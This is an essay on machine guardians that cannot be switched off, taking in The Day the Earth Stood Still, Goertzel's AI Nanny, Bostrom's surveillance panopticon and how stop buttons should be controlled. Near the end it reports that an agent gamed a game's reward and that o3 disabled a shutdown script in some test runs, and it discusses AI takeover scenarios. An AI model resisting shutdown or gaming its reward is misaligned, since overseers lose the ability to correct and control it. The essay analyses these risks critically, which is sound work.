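The 1951 Hollywood film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* ends with a speech in favour of a machine guardian that nobody can switch off. Klaatu, a visitor from another planet, lands in Washington with a giant robot called Gort. Soldiers shoot him twice, the second time fatally, and Gort revives him long enough to deliver his message. He says the other planets have built robots as their police and given them absolute power in matters of aggression. "This power cannot be revoked," he says, in the version of the speech on IMDb. The robots act automatically at the first sign of violence, so the planets live in peace without armies. If people on Earth extend their violence into space, the robots will reduce Earth to "a burned-out cinder".

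According to TCM's *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, the screenplay is based on Harry Bates's story "Farewell to the Master" (1940), in which the master turns out to be the robot. The film is less consistent about who is in charge. Klaatu teaches a woman named Helen three words to say to the robot Gort if anything happens to him, and Gort stops advancing on her when she says them, so a person could evidently call off at least one of the robot policemen.

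### The case for having no off switch

Klaatu's argument is about deterrence. A government planning an attack will ask whether the robots will respond. If someone can switch them off, the government may bribe or capture that person first, or hope that he loses his nerve. Each planet also gave up its army on the understanding that no other planet could call off the robots.

Suppose an attacker gains *G* if the robots do nothing and loses *L* if they act, and the probability that they act is *q*. He expects to profit only if (1 − *q*)*G* > *qL*, or equivalently *q* < *G* / (*G* + *L*). If the loss is nine times the gain, a 10 per cent chance of punishment is enough to deter him. If the loss is a thousand times the gain, as it might be when the penalty is obliteration, a chance of one in a thousand is enough.

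This seems to make irrevocability unnecessary, since robots that people usually switched off would still be too dangerous to provoke. But *q* depends on *L*, because people are unlikely to burn a planet over a small raid, and attackers know it. The more terrible the penalty, the more the threat depends on taking the decision away from people. People would be willing to impose a milder penalty, so it would avoid this difficulty. A guardian that physically stops attacks, as a watchbird does, hardly needs a threat, so the main reason to build it without an off switch is that an attacker might seize the switch.

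The first argument against making a machine guardian's power irrevocable is that the machine may act on a mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. His superiors might have reached the same conclusion, but a machine that acted at the first sign of violence would have responded before anyone could do so.

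G. Scott Huggins, writing in *Sci Phi Journal*, compares Klaatu's system to massive retaliation, the American policy of the 1950s that threatened to answer an attack with nuclear weapons. He points out that the policy did not stop Soviet aggression in Hungary. That example supports Klaatu's system more than Huggins allows, because nobody believed that Americans would start a nuclear war over Hungary, and an automatic system is meant to remove doubt about whether the threat will be carried out. A better objection, from a comment below the article, is that Klaatu's penalty kills a whole planet for the decisions of some of its inhabitants. The commenter asks why such advanced people did not send robots after the individuals who were about to start a war.

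*The Day The Earth Stood Still (1951)* (2018), a post on the blog Robotics Through Science Fiction, is more reassuring about Gort. It argues that although no human can override him, he can only do what his programming allows, so he will not suddenly decide to run the planet. But the watchbirds did harm without deciding to run the country. They kept to their job of preventing murder but widened what counted as murder. Gort could do as much harm if he widened what counts as aggression, and even a fixed definition could be wrong from the start.

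### A power that could interfere

A guardian whose power can't be withdrawn might leave people unfree even if it never makes a mistake, according to a theory of freedom that the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has developed since the 1990s. Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) explains that, under this definition, one party dominates another if it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices the other could otherwise make.

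Pettit's usual example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. In Pettit's view, being left alone does not make the slave free, because the master could change his mind at any time, so the slave has to stay in his favour. Hamilton also mentions a person who constantly praises a bad-tempered partner to avoid an outburst. Nobody has stopped this person from doing anything, but fear of the partner shapes what they say.

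In *Better living through chemistry*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow applies the theory to the God Machine, an imaginary computer that changes the minds of would-be murderers. A technique that can remove a wish to murder could also remove a wish to emigrate or to vote for the opposition. Even a decent woman, with whom the machine never interferes, keeps those wishes only because it leaves them alone. Sparrow concludes that the machine takes away people's freedom altogether, not just their freedom to do wrong.

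The police could also arrest this woman tomorrow, but few people would call her a slave. On Pettit's account, power dominates people only when they have no adequate control over it. Police officers answer to courts, and voters can replace the politicians who direct them, so she does not need to please any particular officer. Sparrow's conclusion therefore depends on who controls the God Machine.

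Citizens would find a machine guardian hard to control, because nobody can feel it working. If it started removing people's wish to emigrate, they would notice only that they no longer wanted to go.

Sparrow contrasts this with moral education. A teacher who tells a child not to hit people must be prepared to justify the rule, and the child may grow up to give her a good argument against it. The God Machine does not offer reasons or respond to them. Sparrow accepts that the loss of freedom could in theory be worth the lives saved, but he thinks real governments would be more likely to use such technology to make people docile. He adds that a society with institutions strong enough to prevent that misuse would probably not need the technology to deal with war, terrorism and climate change, the problems he has in mind. This argument is less convincing for murder, which still happens in well-governed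 countries.

### Can a rule be a master?

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, use Pettit's theory to defend machines. They argue that domination requires an agent who can impose his will, and that an automated system has no will, so replacing an official with one should make people freer. Their example is the police officer who may search anyone he reasonably suspects. The standard is vague and courts often defer to him, so people on the street depend on his judgement even if he is honest. A machine that applied a precise rule would treat everyone alike, and nobody would have to be polite to it to avoid a search.

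Sparks and Jayaram acknowledge that a machine can carry out somebody else's will. A bank could write its own interests into software that decides who gets a loan, and the customers would be no freer than before. They answer that automation reduces domination provided that citizens or their representatives control the rules, people can contest decisions, and the system considers only factors that everyone can accept as relevant. They also borrow the political theorist Frank Lovett's argument that even rules made by a dominant group reduce its domination somewhat if it announces them in advance, because people then know what to expect and can plan their lives without currying favour.

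Lovett's argument is a good one for speed cameras, but it does not work for the watchbirds because they keep changing their rules, even though they have no will in the ordinary sense. Sheckley's sleepy driver leaves his ignition key alone because he cannot predict what will happen if he touches it, and the slave humours his master for much the same reason. Automation is attractive in Lovett's argument because people know the rules, and they cannot know the rules of a machine that learns in secret.

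Hamilton shows that people may adapt to a system that has not yet interfered with them. A man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser window in case advertisements for rings appear on his partner's screen and spoil the surprise. Similarly, a person who knew that software scanned her messages for signs of violence might stop making dark jokes.

The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke, whose objection Sparks and Jayaram discuss, denies that domination requires anyone's will. A mugger in a park could overpower a man or a woman, but in a sexist society the law would punish him for attacking a man and might not protect a woman. Gädeke thinks the woman is dominated because of this difference in standing. By the same reasoning, a guardian that applied one rule to everybody could still dominate members of one group if it often misidentified them and they had no effective way to complain.

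Fixing the rules permanently would stop anyone from using the machine for a new purpose, but it would also bind later generations, like the unalterable creed Kant argued against. Earth is in a similar position at the end of the film. Klaatu tells his audience that the decision rests with them, but other planets have already decided what counts as aggression and what the penalty is.

### Guarding the whole world

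The Canadian technologist Douglas Parkhill suggested a milder version of Klaatu's system in his 1966 book *The Challenge of the Computer Utility*, which was about selling computing power like electricity. The United States was then joining the command systems of its armed forces to those of the CIA and the State Department. Parkhill thought that in some "more rational world" the Americans might connect this network to a Soviet one and create a "global peace-control system under the United Nations", which could police an arms-control agreement and direct international peacekeeping forces.

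Two governments that trusted each other enough to connect their command systems would already have solved much of the problem. Connecting them would also let a fault or an intruder spread from one to the other. Wiener's warning about the people who use governing machines applies here, since somebody at the United Nations would have to give the system its orders. A system that only monitored both sides would be more realistic, but if they were free to dismiss it, either could end the monitoring. The INF Treaty of 1987 let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites, and either side could leave. The United States did so in 2019, after accusing Russia of cheating.

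The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted something that nobody could leave. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, argues that nobody can halt technological progress, which allows smaller and smaller groups to do greater and greater damage. He also thinks nobody knows how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would certainly be benevolent. He therefore proposes a moderately superhuman one, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots, to keep the peace while people work on the harder problem. (By "moderately" he means about as far above humans as humans are above apes.) He would give it these limits and duties, among others:

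- It must not change its basic goals or rapidly increase its own intelligence.
- It must hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- It must prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to do its job.
- It must not do anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand.
- It must keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it has misunderstood its goals.

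The Nanny would apply all these limits to itself. It would have to predict what the majority would oppose and judge which critics were thoughtful, and nobody could overrule it if it was wrong. A strong majority might also approve of harming a minority. The handover would not return power to people, since the successor is another AI, and it might not happen at all, because a more intelligent AI could threaten the Nanny's control.

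Goertzel discusses several of these problems frankly. He says that the Nanny would have no reason to become selfish, because greed is a feature of human psychology, not of intelligence in general, and that people could launch it again if 200 years proved too short. When he imagines someone discovering a fatal flaw just after the Nanny takes over, he replies only "Oops." He calls the idea odious but says that government is odious too, and asks for a less odious alternative that would work. The comparison with government is weak on the most important point, because people can vote a government out or, failing that, overthrow it.

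A nanny is supposed to leave when the children grow up, but the abstract of Goertzel's later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also mentions one designed to hold back the Singularity "eternally". (The Singularity is the point at which AI improves itself so fast that nobody can foresee the result.) A wiki article, *Nanny AI*, reports an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who think that making such a system safe would require solving most of the problems of making a benevolent superintelligence. If they are right, the Nanny would not provide the extra time it is meant to provide. One reader of Goertzel's essay asked whether anyone had seen *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a film in which American and Soviet defence computers connect to each other and take over the world.

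Real AI systems have failed to follow much simpler goals and limits. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and it went round in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit group, gave OpenAI's o3 model some maths problems and told it to allow itself to be shut down. In 7 of 100 runs, the model disabled the shutdown script. Palisade suggested that training may have rewarded solving problems more than following instructions. The researchers could still switch the model off in these tests, but nobody could switch off the Nanny after it had taken control of the robots.

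### Bostrom's black ball

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One example would be a way for anyone to make a nuclear weapon from common materials. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless people change the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, there is no effective way to solve the worst problems between states, and people have a wide variety of motives.

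Klaatu's threat would not deter people who would destroy a city even if they were certain to be caught or killed. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this, which would mean over 8,000 people in the world. Someone would have to stop them before they acted.

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what this might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck, and software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the video and may question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate body parts, and other people and machines monitor the officers. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost $140 a person each year, less than 1 per cent of the world's income.

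The system would need to be extraordinarily accurate. Suppose it matched the invented detector A, which catches 70 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000. In a population of eight billion with 8,000 plotters, it would miss 2,400 plotters and flag about 800,000 innocent people, a hundred for each plotter. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He may be right about the public, but the policy would not have saved the cities, because 2,400 plotters would still be free.

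Bostrom is less keen on mass surveillance than his critics sometimes suggest. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay, called his plan a "one-size-fits-all antidote", though its writer admitted to some sloppy language after a reader objected. Bostrom told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". It gives a reason for surveillance but leaves open whether the reasons against it are stronger. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a bad world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He also recommends starting with narrower measures, such as closer supervision of dangerous biological research.

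But he does argue that it may be necessary to build the system before anyone knows it is needed, because a dangerous discovery could spread within days and the cameras would take years to install. He accepts that even a system on standby could make oppression more likely. A partial remedy would be to require permission from several independent bodies before it could operate.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggests that surveillance might produce some of the people it is supposed to catch. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is poor evidence about terrorists, but even a small effect would be serious. If one person in a million would attack anyway, and living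 under surveillance persuaded one more in a million, the number of attackers would double. Ćirković would rather have experts map possible technologies in advance, so that the catastrophic ones, or "black balls", can be identified and left undeveloped. This would be less oppressive than surveillance, but the map would also help anyone looking for a black ball.

### What could keep a guardian within limits?

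Consent is the most natural safeguard for a paternalistic guardian, because the person who consents is the one the guardian protects. *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, an essay in Noema, proposes a right that would include making one's own decisions where automated systems are in use. Such a right suits a health app or a speed limiter on an empty road. But it cannot let people opt out of a guardian against murder, because murderers would opt out. Consent to that kind of guardian has to be collective, through a vote that later voters can reverse. Consent also requires a tolerable alternative, which Klaatu does not offer.

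Limits on a machine guardian's scope are more dependable when they are built into the equipment than when they exist only in its instructions. An alcohol detector can keep a car from starting, but no new owner or government could use it to find out what the driver thinks of the president. The freedom tag records everything, so its limits depend on software and on the people who run it. Sparrow raises a similar objection to the God Machine, because its powers go far beyond the job its inventors gave it.

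If a guardian's power has an expiry date, its supporters have to argue for it again, but this check weakens if renewal becomes routine. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which gave 16 surveillance powers an expiry date at the end of 2005. Congress then made 14 of them permanent and extended the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. An expiry date is more effective if the machine stops working unless people act to renew it. Goertzel's Nanny instead keeps its power until it hands over control.

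An appeal to a person can correct a mistake that the rules did not foresee. Sparks and Jayaram point out that it also brings back human discretion, and they consider automating appeals too. Automating both stages would be consistent, but a second machine with the same rules would probably repeat the first one's error. People also can't appeal unless they know that the machine has acted. Someone whose mind the God Machine has changed doesn't know it, so he can't complain to a judge as a wrongly arrested man could.

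Laws can make these safeguards compulsory. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or an assessment of their personality. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Police may still use software to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts. Because of the word "solely", a police force whose officers add their own judgement can argue that the ban does not apply. If those officers usually agree with the software's score, the result may be much the same as relying on the score alone.

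The Act also requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used by police and courts. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output, and halt it with a stop button or similar means. For remote face recognition, two people must separately confirm a match, though national law can waive this for the police. These requirements are close to what the research on reliance recommends, but the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government would almost certainly put a guardian like Bostrom's in that category.

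### Who should hold the switch?

A stop button raises Klaatu's problem again, because an attacker may get to whoever controls it. Dividing the control among several people helps. Suppose five keyholders can stop a guardian. An attacker has a 5 per cent chance of bribing or frightening each of them, and each has a 20 per cent chance of failing to notice a serious fault. (These figures are invented, and they assume that the keyholders are independent of one another.)

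| Keyholders who must agree to stop it | Chance that an attacker gets it stopped | Chance that it keeps running despite a serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 23% | 0.03% |
| Any three | 0.1% | 6% |
| All five | Almost zero | 67% |
| Nobody can stop it | Zero | 100% |

With three keys, the attacker's chance is so small that the guardian deters him almost as well as Klaatu's robots would, and people can still usually stop it when it goes wrong. Klaatu's case for making the guardian's power irrevocable therefore looks weak, as long as the keyholders are independent. If one government appoints all five, it can replace them together, and if they all rely on the guardian's own reports, one false report may deceive them all.

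The number of keys needed to shut down a guardian should depend on what it does. If a city's watchbirds stopped flying for a day, the police would still be there, so it would be reasonable to let any one keyholder ground them. The choice is harder for a guardian against weapons that could destroy cities, because a day without it or a day with a faulty one might be a disaster.
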